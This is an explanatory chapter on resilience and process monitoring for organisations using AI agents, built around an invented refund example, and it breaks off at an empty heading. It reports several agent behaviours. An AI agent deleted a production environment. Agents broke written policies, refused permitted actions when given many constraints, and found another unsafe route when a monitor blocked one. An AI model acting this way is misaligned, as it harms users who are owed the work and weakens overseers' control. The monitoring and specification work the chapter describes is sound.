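# Resilience in organisations that use AI agents: noticing when conditions change and work departs from its intended process

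## What resilience means in an organisation that uses AI

Resilience is the ability of an organisation or other system to keep serving its purpose when events go beyond what its designers prepared it for. Safety researchers have studied it in settings including emergency medicine, space mission control and the running of large websites. It now also matters to organisations that give part of their work to artificial intelligence (AI). That work can go wrong in two ways. The AI system may depart from the process the organisation intended, or it may follow that process even though conditions have changed since someone wrote it down.

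### People and machines as one system

The idea of a socio-technical system comes from research on British coal mining that the Tavistock Institute in London began in 1949. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, describes miners on a new seam in South Yorkshire who had organised themselves into small self-regulating groups. He recalls that they had high output, few accidents and little absenteeism, while the conventional parts of the same pit did badly. He says this led him to treat the people and the equipment as a single object of study.

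A socio-technical system consists of the people, tools, rules and organisation that produce a result together, and anyone explaining the result has to analyse them together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example that involves AI. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. No single component appears to have failed, and an engineer who tested the retrieval software, the model and the technician separately might well find no fault in any of them.

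### Agents and copilots

The word "agent" has no standard definition, even among leading companies. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI describes systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. Here, "agent" means an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal and acts through tools, such as a database or a payment service, with or without a person's approval of each step. A copilot makes suggestions or drafts for a person, who decides and acts.

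Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Copilots are at the lowest level, where the user plans the work and the system does only what the user has asked for or approved. (Their "operator" is the user at that level. In the chapters below, an operator is a person responsible for running, supervising or repairing the system in daily use.) Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have a great deal if it runs unattended in the background.

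An organisation can use the same model as a copilot in one department and as an agent in the next, but this changes who can notice trouble. A person using a copilot at least has each case in front of them before anything happens, whereas an agent's work may go unseen until afterwards. People also do not always know when to step in. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

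### A refund in six steps

An invented retailer will serve as the running example. It sells household goods online and has given its refunds to an agent, which works through six steps for every request:

1. receive the request
2. verify the purchase
3. check the refund policy
4. obtain approval
5. pay
6. notify the customer

A copilot helps the staff who handle exceptions, such as a customer who paid with a gift card that has since expired. It drafts a reply and proposes a decision, and a member of staff makes the final decision. The socio-technical system includes the agent and the copilot, as well as these staff, the payment service, the policy, and the managers who wrote the policy and can change it.

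Suppose the agent skips a step in one refund out of 500 and pays without getting approval. Anyone who compares the record of that refund with the list above will see the missing step, provided the retailer has written its process down in a form that allows the comparison.

Now suppose the policy lets customers keep any item that cost less than 30 euros, because the return postage would cost about as much as the item is worth. In October the manufacturer of a 25-euro power bank, a portable battery for charging phones, discovers that the cells can catch fire. A customer writes that hers gets hot and asks for a refund. The agent receives the request, verifies the purchase, finds the rule, obtains approval, pays 25 euros and sends the standard message, which tells her that she may keep the item or give it away. It has performed all six steps correctly, but the policy is no longer right for this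 product, so a dangerous battery is still in somebody's home.

Comparing the record of this refund with the six steps reveals no departure. The remedies also differ. The retailer has to correct the agent to fix the missing approval, perhaps by blocking payment until an approval exists, but it has to change the policy to fix the power bank problem. Following the current policy more strictly would make things worse, since a member of staff who broke the rule and asked for the battery back would be the one whose work looked irregular. The case is also harder than the one in Pan and colleagues, where a newer procedure existed but the assistant failed to retrieve it, because nobody at the retailer has written the newer policy yet.

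### Reliability and robustness

NIST, the US standards institute, follows an international standard in defining reliability as an item's ability to do what is required of it over a set period, under set conditions, without failing. Pan and colleagues write that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence holds only while the conditions stay materially the same.

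The retailer's reliability figures therefore include the skipped approvals, as one failure in 500 refunds, but not the power banks. If failure means a departure from the six steps, the agent did not fail when it handled the power banks. The retailer could widen the definition to cover any refund that leaves a hazardous product with a customer, but somebody would have had to think of hazardous products beforehand.

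Robustness is how well a system withstands disturbances that its designers foresaw, though usage of the term varies. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count robustness as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety (meaning that failures do limited harm), but measure it separately. They run an agent's tasks once under normal conditions and again with a disturbance, such as a tool that times out, data fields in a new order or a request in different words. The robustness score is the second accuracy divided by the first, capped at 1. A refund agent that decides 90% of cases correctly under normal conditions and 81% when the payment service times out would score 0.9. The test can only cover disturbances that the tester has thought of.

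Their measure of consistent outcomes is meant to be independent of accuracy. The tester runs the same task several times, takes the share of successes, *p*, and scores the task as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, such as an agent that tells every owner of a faulty power bank to keep it.

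Rabanser and colleagues applied twelve such metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only a little over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen noticeably faster. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are newer than any of those 15, so the gap may have changed, but the reason for measuring reliability and accuracy separately still holds.

A good record is weak evidence of how a system will behave in new conditions, and this is true of ordinary software as well as AI agents. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists failures at large organisations in November 2026. Microsoft traced a nearly 24-hour outage of its office services to a bug it had introduced in July, and the safeguards that should have confined the problem to one region did not work. Workday, which supplies business software, had an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies.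 The cause was an unintended connection between its production databases and the environment it had prepared for disaster recovery.

### Four meanings of resilience

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, groups the uses of the word "resilience" around four concepts in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015). The examples in the table come from the invented retailer.

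| Concept | What the system does | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returns to its earlier state after a shock | The payment service fails for an afternoon, and the agent clears the backlog by evening |
| Robustness | Keeps working through disturbances that its designers foresaw | The payment service times out, and the agent tries again as its programmers intended |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretches when a surprise takes it to the edge of what it can handle | Staff hear about the fires, halt refunds for power banks and arrange to collect them, although no rule covers the case |
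| Sustained adaptability | Keeps its ability to adapt as conditions go on changing | Over several years and several changes of AI system, the retailer still has people with the time and authority to do this |

Resilience here mainly means graceful extensibility. *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, a guide for military planners from the Energy Academic Group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes systems that rebound as returning to their previous function. Rebound is therefore unsuitable as the main sense, because at the retailer the previous function is the problem. If the agent went down for a day and was then fully restored, it would resume telling people to keep their power banks.

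In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) contrasts graceful extensibility with brittleness, the rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past its limits. He argues that because resources are finite, every system has a limited range within which it can respond and will sooner or later meet events at the edge of that range. Growing demands use up the system's spare capacity, which he calls saturation, and leave it unable to respond to the next event. Suppose the retailer's staff can handle 200 exceptions a day and normally receive 150, and the power banks bring 400 more a day. Unless the staff can borrow colleagues, drop less urgent work or change how they sort the cases, the queue grows by 350 a day. An extensible organisation finds such resources and changes its priorities, as hospital emergency departments do after an accident with many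 casualties.

Woods names three ways this capacity breaks down. A system may run out of responses as problems cascade, its parts may work at cross-purposes, or it may get stuck in outdated approaches. The last fits the power banks. People keep using a method that used to work and, under pressure to produce, explain away growing evidence that the world has changed. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, where the organisation discounted signs that the system was operating well outside its limits.

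*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) describes resilience as a readiness to adapt, which includes the ability to recognise whether continuing with the plan is still adequate. It often is, so resilience does not require constant change. Shuttle mission controllers practised for anomalies while expecting the next one to differ from all those they had practised. The working definition in the chapter *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* covers adjustments that a system makes before a disturbance, as well as during and after it. For example, a retailer that reads manufacturers' safety notices might change its policy before the first customer complains.

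The evidence for these ideas comes mostly from case studies of organisations that coped with surprises or failed to. These studies can show in detail what people did and what resources they used, but they are much less useful for predicting how resilient a particular retailer will be next year. An organisation can also measure its failure rate far more easily than its ability to adapt to surprises.

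### False alarms and misses

Someone or something has to signal a surprise before anyone can respond to it. A sensor is any instrument, check or person that can do this, such as a program that compares refunds with the six steps or an employee who finds it odd that so many batteries get hot. A sensor can fail by giving a warning when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by giving no warning when something is (a miss).

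Making a check stricter usually means fewer missed problems but more false alarms. When problems are rare, most warnings can be false even if the check seldom flags sound work. In an invented example, a retailer issues 10,000 refunds a week, and 20 of them lack approval. The records are untidy, so an automatic check has to judge whether each approval is genuine. A strict setting catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 2% of the approved refunds, or about 200 false alarms. Staff then have about 219 warnings to open, and fewer than one in eleven points to a real problem. A looser setting that flags only 0.2% of approved refunds cuts the false alarms to about 20, but it might catch only 12 of the real cases. The same arithmetic applies to any rare fault. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed case does and on how long staff keep taking warnings seriously when most are false.

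Where a miss can kill people, designers add another barrier behind the sensor. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) analyses an AI system that monitors the transfer of liquid hydrogen fuel and predicts whether the gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. A correct warning gives the operators time to act, and if the system misses the danger, the plant still has an automatic emergency shutdown. The paper also describes how a small sensor glitch and an operator's slight doubt can combine so that nobody acts on a critical warning. This is a failure of response rather than a miss in the sense used here, because the system did give the warning.

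A sensor's silence counts as a miss only if the sensor was supposed to detect what happened. A perfect check for missing approvals would catch every skipped approval and raise no false alarms, but it would flag none of the power-bank refunds. How can an organisation describe its work so that departures from the intended process are visible, and how can it find out that a process the agent follows exactly no longer suits current conditions? What do operators need to understand to notice either problem, does using AI erode that understanding, and does losing it make the organisation less resilient? Once there is a warning, what determines whether anyone acts on it in time?

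## Writing down the expected process

An expected process is an explicit statement of the steps, limits, assumptions and purpose that an organisation wants a piece of work to follow. The retailer's six steps give the order of the work, but they leave out how much the agent may pay in a day, what has to be true for the 30-euro rule to make sense, and why the retailer gives refunds. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, a manifesto on managing work that agents carry out, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual formal languages for processes leave the goal largely implicit, even though textbooks define a process by the goal it serves.

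A deviation is a difference between the expected process and a trace, the recorded sequence of events in one case. A program can detect deviations only if the expected process is written down, because it cannot compare a trace with what a manager has in mind. Statistics cannot replace the written process because they only show which cases are unusual. A refund with five events may be correct even if most have six, and a mistake that the agent makes every time will not look unusual.

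### Work as imagined and work as done

Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of resilience engineering, distinguishes work as imagined, which is what managers and procedure writers have in mind, from work as done, which is what people actually do. The two usually differ because no procedure writer can foresee every condition, so the people doing the work adapt when they meet conditions the procedure doesn't cover.

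Suppose that until the retailer had an agent, its staff always rang the warehouse before refunding anything expensive, to check that the parcel had come back, but nobody wrote this down. The agent follows the six written steps and refunds customers for parcels that never come back. Its traces match the written process even though the retailer has lost a safeguard.

A written procedure can also contain a rule that the work has never followed. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, found an extreme example when they checked recorded conversations of AI customer-service agents against the written policies of a benchmark, τ²-bench, which normally scores only the final state of the database. All three policies forbid an agent to write to the customer and use a tool in the same turn. One model, Claude 3.7, broke that rule in 97–99% of the conversations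 that the benchmark had scored as successes. When a task counted only if the model completed it four times out of four without breaking any rule, the model scored 0% in all three domains. With that one rule left out, it scored 59%, 26% and 19%.

A checker that enforced the rule as written would flag nearly every case, and staff would soon ignore everything it flagged. The organisation has to decide whether the rule matters, and then either change the work or delete the rule. Calvanese and colleagues mention another approach, inferring rules from the traces of agents that behave well. This starts from work as done, but it copies bad habits along with good ones and misses anything that left no record, probably including the calls to the warehouse.

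### An ordered list of steps

A flowchart is the most familiar way to state an expectation. In BPMN, a standard notation for business processes, the diagram fixes which activity follows which, including the branches, and a trace conforms if a reader can follow it through the diagram from start to finish. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) argues that dividing work into a standard sequence of tasks makes decisions follow a predictable path, so the system is easier to debug and compliance is easier to enforce.

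The drawback is that an ordered list rules out a great deal that nobody minds. If the refund agent checks the policy before it verifies the purchase, the trace no longer matches, although the customer gets the same money. Calvanese and colleagues give the example of an agent that rejects late student assignments. Its instructions could be to look up the student's name and ID, record them in a database and then email the student. Or a single prohibition could replace all three steps: never delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent can then choose its own order. (The prohibition also no longer requires a database record, so whoever makes the swap should be sure that nobody needs one.)

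### Rules about order

"No payment before approval" is a rule of this looser sort. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, expresses it as:

(¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

The symbols have these meanings:

- *pay* and *approve* are true at a point in the trace if the event there is a payment or an approval.
- ¬ means "not".
- U means "until". The statement on its left must hold at every point before the one on its right becomes true, and the one on the right must become true at some point.
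- ∨ means "or".
- G means "always", at every point up to the end of the trace.

So either no payment happens until there is an approval, or no payment happens at all. Without the second case, every request that staff reject would break the rule, because U requires that an approval eventually comes. Xiao and colleagues use a formula of the same form for the rule that an agent may issue a refund only after a policy check.

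A standard method turns such a formula into a simple state machine. The one for this rule needs three states. It starts in "not yet approved", and an approval moves it to "approved", where it stays. A payment before approval moves it permanently to "violated". Because the machine reads one event at a time, the retailer can run it on old traces or put it between the agent and the payment service, where it can stop a payment before any money moves.

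A single approval satisfies the rule for the rest of the case, so the rule permits two payments after one approval, or a payment of 250 euros after an approval for 25. Unlike a list of steps, a set of rules also allows whatever its author did not think of, including steps in a strange order. Suppose the retailer's only rules are that approval comes before payment and payment before notification. With receipt of the request fixed as the first event, the other five steps can occur in 120 orders. Twenty of them satisfy both rules, and in some of those the agent verifies the purchase only after paying.

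Some rules require one event to follow another. For example, G (pay → F notify) means that whenever there is a payment, a notification must eventually follow (→ means "if … then" and F means "eventually"). A monitor cannot detect a violation of this rule while the case is still open, because the notification may still be sent. The monitor that Xiao and colleagues built keeps the obligation pending, reminds the agent of it at the end of the session and records a failure if the session closes without the notification.

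Other rules depend on facts outside the sequence of events. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a retail policy requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions contained the policy. To catch this, the checker has to look up the order and compare payment methods.

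That case also shows that writing a rule into an agent's instructions can have little effect. Xiao and colleagues compared several ways of giving an agent a procedure. They used 280 customer-service tasks, some permitted by the procedure and some forbidden.

| How the agent received the procedure | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% |
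| In its instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judged each action | 24% | 98% |
| A program checked each action against formal rules | 90% | 98% |

When the researchers switched to a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while the program still blocked 98%. Two of the three authors work for the company whose software the tool grew out of, so an independent repetition would help. Kamath and colleagues got a similar result with a different tool. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the policies in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. Enforcement raised both to 100% and slightly increased the share of tasks they completed. Newer models may follow instructions better than these did, but an external check does not depend on which model the retailer uses.

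A formal check is only as good as its formula, and formulas are hard to get right. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A wrong formula is worse than none if people trust it. Rules can also be missing. The rules that Xiao and colleagues tested caught about 75% of recorded unsafe cases. Correcting the most important input by hand raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, and the researchers attribute the remaining quarter to situations that no rule covered.

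### Limits on outcomes

A limit on outcomes restricts results, however the agent reaches them. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the limit is 42 dollars per refund, and the monitor stops a proposed refund of 50 dollars even though an approval exists. The retailer might also cap the daily total. If it normally refunds about 40,000 euros a day and sets the cap at 60,000, a burst of fraud could trigger the cap even if every refund followed all six steps.

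The counters in Xiao and colleagues' tool each cover only one session, so an organisation that wants a daily total needs a separate counter that covers all sessions. Otherwise, an agent that may not pay 80 euros at once could pay 40 euros in each of two sessions.

Totals can also hide a surge in refunds for one product. If 400 owners of power banks ask for refunds on one day, they add 10,000 euros, and the day's total of 50,000 stays below the cap. The same requests would exceed a cap of 20 refunds per product per day by mid-morning. The retailer can set such a cap without having thought of burning batteries, as long as someone has noticed that a sudden run of refunds on one product usually has a cause. But neither cap would show what that cause is, and the first customer with a hot battery wouldn't trigger either one.

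### Assumptions with owners

Any process relies on facts that its steps do not mention. Xiao and colleagues include these facts in their rules by writing each rule as a contract that pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent's conduct. For instance, if the policy service supplies valid refund limits, the agent will stay within them. When the assumption fails, their monitor reports that failure separately and does not count it as misconduct by the agent. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) likewise has agents pursue their goals under stated assumptions about how others behave.

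In logic, a promise of the form "if A, then G" holds automatically whenever A is false. An agent can therefore have a spotless record of compliance during a month in which the assumptions behind its rules were wrong. A monitor can check an assumption only if it can see the relevant facts, and Xiao and colleagues' monitor sees tool results, user messages and permissions. It has no access to the price of postage or the chemistry of a battery unless someone connects a source. So each assumption needs a person who answers for it and a way of checking it. The retailer's list might begin like this:

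| Assumption | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Returning an item worth 30 euros costs about 30 euros | Logistics manager | Compare with the carrier's price list every quarter |
| Items that customers may keep are safe to own | Product safety manager | Compare the product list with safety notices every morning |
| The purchase database is current when the agent reads it | Database engineer | Raise an alert if the newest order is more than ten minutes old |
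| Whoever approves a refund has looked at it | Head of refunds | Review a sample of approvals given within five seconds |

The second line covers the power banks, but without an owner and a check it would only have shown afterwards that somebody had once thought of the risk. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail site had an outage in March 2026 after an AI agent took inaccurate advice from an old wiki. Assumptions such as "our internal documents are up to date" rarely have an owner or a check.

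### Deriving constraints with STPA

One way to decide which rules and assumptions to write down is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It starts from the harm to be prevented. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe four steps in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Third, they work out how each control action in the diagram could be unsafe. Fourth, they look for the reasons why that might happen.

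At the retailer, managers control the agent through the policy, and the agent controls the payment service through payment instructions. Arrows pointing down the diagram stand for commands and arrows pointing up for feedback, such as a confirmation that a payment went through or a monthly report to the managers. Barrett and colleagues give four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the instruction to pay, they yield constraints directly:

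| How the action is unsafe | In the refund process | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when necessary | A customer with an approved refund gets no money | Pay every approved refund within three working days |
| Given when unnecessary | The agent pays without approval | No payment before approval |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent pays while the customer's original payment can still bounce | No refund until the original payment has cleared |
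| Continued for the wrong length of time | The agent keeps retrying after a payment has succeeded | At most one successful payment per request |

The method is most useful where every component works as designed. A controller acts on a process model, its picture of the current state of what it controls. A thermostat with a faulty sensor heats a room that is already hot, even though its control rule is sound. The refund agent's model is out of date because its product data still describe the power bank as a harmless accessory. The managers' model is also outdated, because they believe the 30-euro rule costs them only a little stock.

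If the retailer's analysts list "a product injures a customer" as a loss, the message "you may keep the item" is an unsafe control action whenever the item is dangerous. They would add a constraint that the agent must not send this message for a product under a safety notice. They would then see that no arrow in their diagram carries safety notices to the agent or to the people who write the policy, so the constraint can't be enforced until someone adds that feedback.

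Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to AI agents. They ask what each person affected by the system values, define losses from those values, and derive requirements from the losses. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting to fit it in, and its email to the user's colleagues gives the reason. No attacker is involved, and reading the calendar, moving the meeting and sending an email are harmless individually. One rule from the analysis bars emails from containing event details that are private to the user, and another requires a notice to every attendee immediately after each change. The researchers checked the rules in a formal model and found no leaks within the bounds of their search, but they have not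 yet built the software to enforce the rules on a running agent.

STPA can also cover the tools that do the checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool for safety analysis and finds hazards such as an unlogged model call or a report sent out with unresolved errors. Barrett and colleagues caution that no hazard analysis method can guarantee a complete list. For example, if the retailer's team thinks of refunds only in terms of money, it will never write down the loss that leads to the battery rule.

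### Intent debt

Even good constraints lose value when nobody remembers the reasons for them. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria, calls this problem intent debt. She defines it as the absence or erosion of the explicit goals, constraints and reasons that guide how a system develops. Intent debt consists of missing or outdated documents, while technical debt consists of flaws in the code and cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system.

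She describes a student team that had been building software quickly until, in week eight of the course, simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When she talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not written the reasons down. In her paper, she argues from experience and earlier research, and does not measure how common intent debt is or how much harm it does.

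Storey proposes several kinds of record. Tests can express what the software is for, so that a failing test shows the system has moved away from its purpose. Decision records state what a team decided, why, and which options it rejected. Agents and people can both use written instructions and playbooks. She stresses that a team should record its reasons when it makes a decision, because recovering them later can be difficult or impossible.

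A decision record for the 30-euro rule would take a few lines:

> Customers may keep items under 30 euros because return postage costs about as much as the item. We decided against asking for a photo of the damage because it annoys honest customers. The rule assumes that the item is harmless and that postage stays near its current price.

A new employee who reads this knows that the rule was about postage and that nobody meant it to cover dangerous goods, which she couldn't tell from the number 30 alone. The record can also go out of date, which is another reason to put its assumptions on the list of things somebody checks.

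An agent needs to know the purpose for a similar reason. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that because an organisation cannot fully control autonomous agents, it must add explicit goals to its process description. Storey warns that agents without this information may pursue the wrong objective or produce work that is technically correct but doesn't serve its purpose. The six steps give the refund agent no reason to treat a hot battery differently from a scratched lampshade. If its instructions add that a refund should put right the customer's loss without leaving anyone in danger, the agent has a reason to consider the customer's remark about heat and can pass the case to a person.

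A purpose is hard to enforce, however, because no program can test whether a refund "put things right". An agent allowed to break a rule whenever the purpose seems to require it might be persuaded to do so by any convincing email. Doshi and colleagues distinguish requirements, which a model can interpret but nobody can verify, from specifications, which a program can check. The retailer can combine them by letting the agent treat the purpose as a reason to stop and ask, but never as a reason to pay without approval.

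### The AWS Kiro disruption

An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows how much can depend on expectations that nobody enforces. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS service that customers use to analyse their spending, failed in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, reported a 13-hour interruption, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, as would normally be the case.

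Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon denied that the second outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

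The accounts of the December event disagree much more about blame than about what happened, and between them they mention several expectations. Software correctly enforced the access controls, and the deletion went ahead because the engineer's role allowed it. But the role had the wrong settings. People had assumed it was narrower than it was, and if anyone was responsible for checking that assumption, the check did not work in time.

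The second approval was customary but not enforced, and AWS made peer review mandatory for production access only after the incident. Kiro's request for authorisation was a default setting, which protects a system only until someone changes or overrides it. Neither side has explained publicly what happened to that request in December. Neither account mentions a limit on outcomes, such as a block on deleting a live environment without a second confirmation. Such a block would have applied whether the engineer or the agent made the error.

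Whether the agent deviated depends on which expectation one uses. It did nothing that its permissions forbade, so an automatic check against them would have found no fault. It clearly departed from the custom of getting a second approval, but no program can detect that when the custom exists only in people's habits.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But engineers usually know what their colleagues would want to be asked about, and that knowledge restrains them even where the software does not. An agent given an operator's permissions can do what the operator can, but without those habits, unless someone writes them down and enforces them. This reading relies on anonymous sources on one side and Amazon, which sells the tool, on the other. Amazon's detailed review was an internal document.

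### Strict limits and looser steps

One objection to tight specifications is that they make work brittle. In Woods's case studies, the people who coped with surprises did so by departing from the plan, and a system that blocks every departure would have stopped them.

Some evidence supports the objection. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, agents that had the procedure in their instructions completed 87% of the permitted tasks when there were only one or two constraints. With ten or more, they completed 18%, because they refused so many actions that were allowed under the procedure. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agent found another. They call this result the verifier tax and note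 that it rests on a single study.

Xiao and colleagues' own monitor did much better. Agents under it completed at least 77% of the permitted tasks, however many constraints there were, possibly because a blocked agent receives a short explanation of what it has to do first, such as checking the policy. The two experiments differ in so many other ways that this remains a guess. Still, they show that strict enforcement need not stop work.

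An organisation can better answer the objection by being strict about limits and purposes and more relaxed about steps. A limit rules out a particular harm without also ruling out the many harmless ways of working that a fixed sequence would exclude. Steps also go out of date sooner. If the retailer changes its payment provider, half of its detailed instructions may be wrong the next day, but "no payment before approval" will still be right.

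Some steps, such as approval by a second person, should be strict because the step itself is the protection. Calvanese and colleagues describe purchasing systems that enforce this approval by making a central program the only way to create and pay an order. A regulator may also insist on a particular sequence. But the retailer can safely let the agent choose whether to check the policy or verify the purchase first.

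Limits can be brittle as well. A cap of 20 refunds per product per day would stop the agent when hundreds of people need to return a dangerous power bank. The retailer therefore needs to plan for what happens when the agent reaches the cap. Xiao and colleagues' tool can block an action, redirect it to a safer one or pass it to a person. Doshi and colleagues would ask for human confirmation only when an action is ambiguous or high-stakes, because people who receive too many requests stop paying attention to them. If the retailer sends requests above the cap to its staff and gives them the authority to raise it, the twenty-first customer with a hot battery will reach someone who can ask what is wrong with the product.

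## Telling a deviation from a useful adaptation

Once the retailer has written down its refund process, it can check every refund against it. Researchers developed this method, called conformance checking, for ordinary business processes before companies had AI agents. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025) note in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* that few organisations use it, partly because many methods need a lot of computation and a process model that the organisation may not have. The comparison can show that a refund departed from the process, but not whether the departure did harm, made no difference or worked better than the process would have.

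Checking only results would miss most departures from the required process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, with another language model playing the customer. The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 13.8% of runs. In one example, an agent files a customer's dispute with the bank correctly but leaves out a notice that US rules require.

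The 13.8% figure depends on a strict standard, under which failing any requirement, however minor, failed the whole run. It also depends on the grader. In 466 runs, the agent reached the right result through the wrong process. A program that checked the order of events and the agent's permissions caught 137 of these. Only a language model acting as judge caught the other 329, because detecting them required interpreting what the agent had told the customer. The judge agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 traces, but the researchers had used those same traces to improve it.

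### What an agent's log must contain

An event log is a collection of traces. For an ordinary process, each event needs a case number, an activity and a time. An agent's log needs more, as in this invented refund:

| Time | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request received | Case number, the customer's message |
| 09:14:03 | Call to the language model | Version of the model, version of its instructions |
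| 09:14:05 | Tool call: look up order | Input: order number. Result: lamp, 48 euros, delivered 2 October |
| 09:14:09 | Tool call: read policy | Policy version 12. Result: refund allowed |
| 09:16:40 | Approval | Name of the approver, amount and payment method on the approver's screen |
| 09:16:42 | Tool call: pay | Input: 48 euros to the original card. Result: payment succeeded |
| 09:16:43 | Message sent | Full text |

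*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the software company SAP, proposes a format of this kind. The format is built on an existing standard so that ordinary process-analysis tools can read it. It has separate events for the user's message, the start and end of an agent's work, and each language model call, tool call and handover to another agent.

The inputs matter because the word "pay" alone doesn't distinguish 48 euros from 480. The approval has to include what the approver saw, or nobody can later tell whether the agent paid the approved amount. The software in Yu and colleagues' benchmark compares the action with the approval before it submits anything, and it records each event in order. Version numbers let the retailer tell whether a change in behaviour began with a new model, new instructions or a new policy. Vu and colleagues point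 out that an agent's behaviour can change with an update while the written process stays the same.

Even a detailed log may not show why an agent skipped a step, because some models provide no record of their reasoning. The log format also treats each conversation as one case, so when a customer asks for two refunds in the same chat, the trace contains two payments and looks like a double payment.

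### Rules and token replay

The simplest way to score a trace is to test it against separate rules, such as "no payment before approval", and calculate the share it satisfies.

Token replay uses the whole process at once. The program draws the process as a chain of steps with a place between each step and the next, and puts a token at the start. Every step takes a token from the place before it and puts one in the place after it. If the trace contains a step whose token is not there, the program supplies the missing token and counts it. At the end, it counts the tokens left over. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (2019) gives the usual formula:

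fitness = ½ (1 − *m*/*c*) + ½ (1 − *r*/*p*)

Here *m* is the number of missing tokens, *c* the number consumed, *r* the number remaining and *p* the number produced. A fitness of 1 means the trace fits the process perfectly.

Suppose the agent receives a request, verifies the purchase, pays, checks the policy and notifies the customer. The payment needs a token that only an approval produces, so the program supplies one. The policy check moves another token to the place before approval, where it stays. If we count the starting token as produced and the final one as consumed, *c* and *p* are both 6, and the fitness is 5/6, or 0.83.

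If the agent does everything in the right order but leaves out the approval, the replay again has one missing and one remaining token, and the fitness is again 0.83. The score doesn't distinguish this case from the first, in which the agent paid before looking at the policy. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) describes another weakness, token flooding. When a trace differs greatly from the process, the program supplies so many tokens that later mistakes can pass as permitted steps.

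### An alignment by hand

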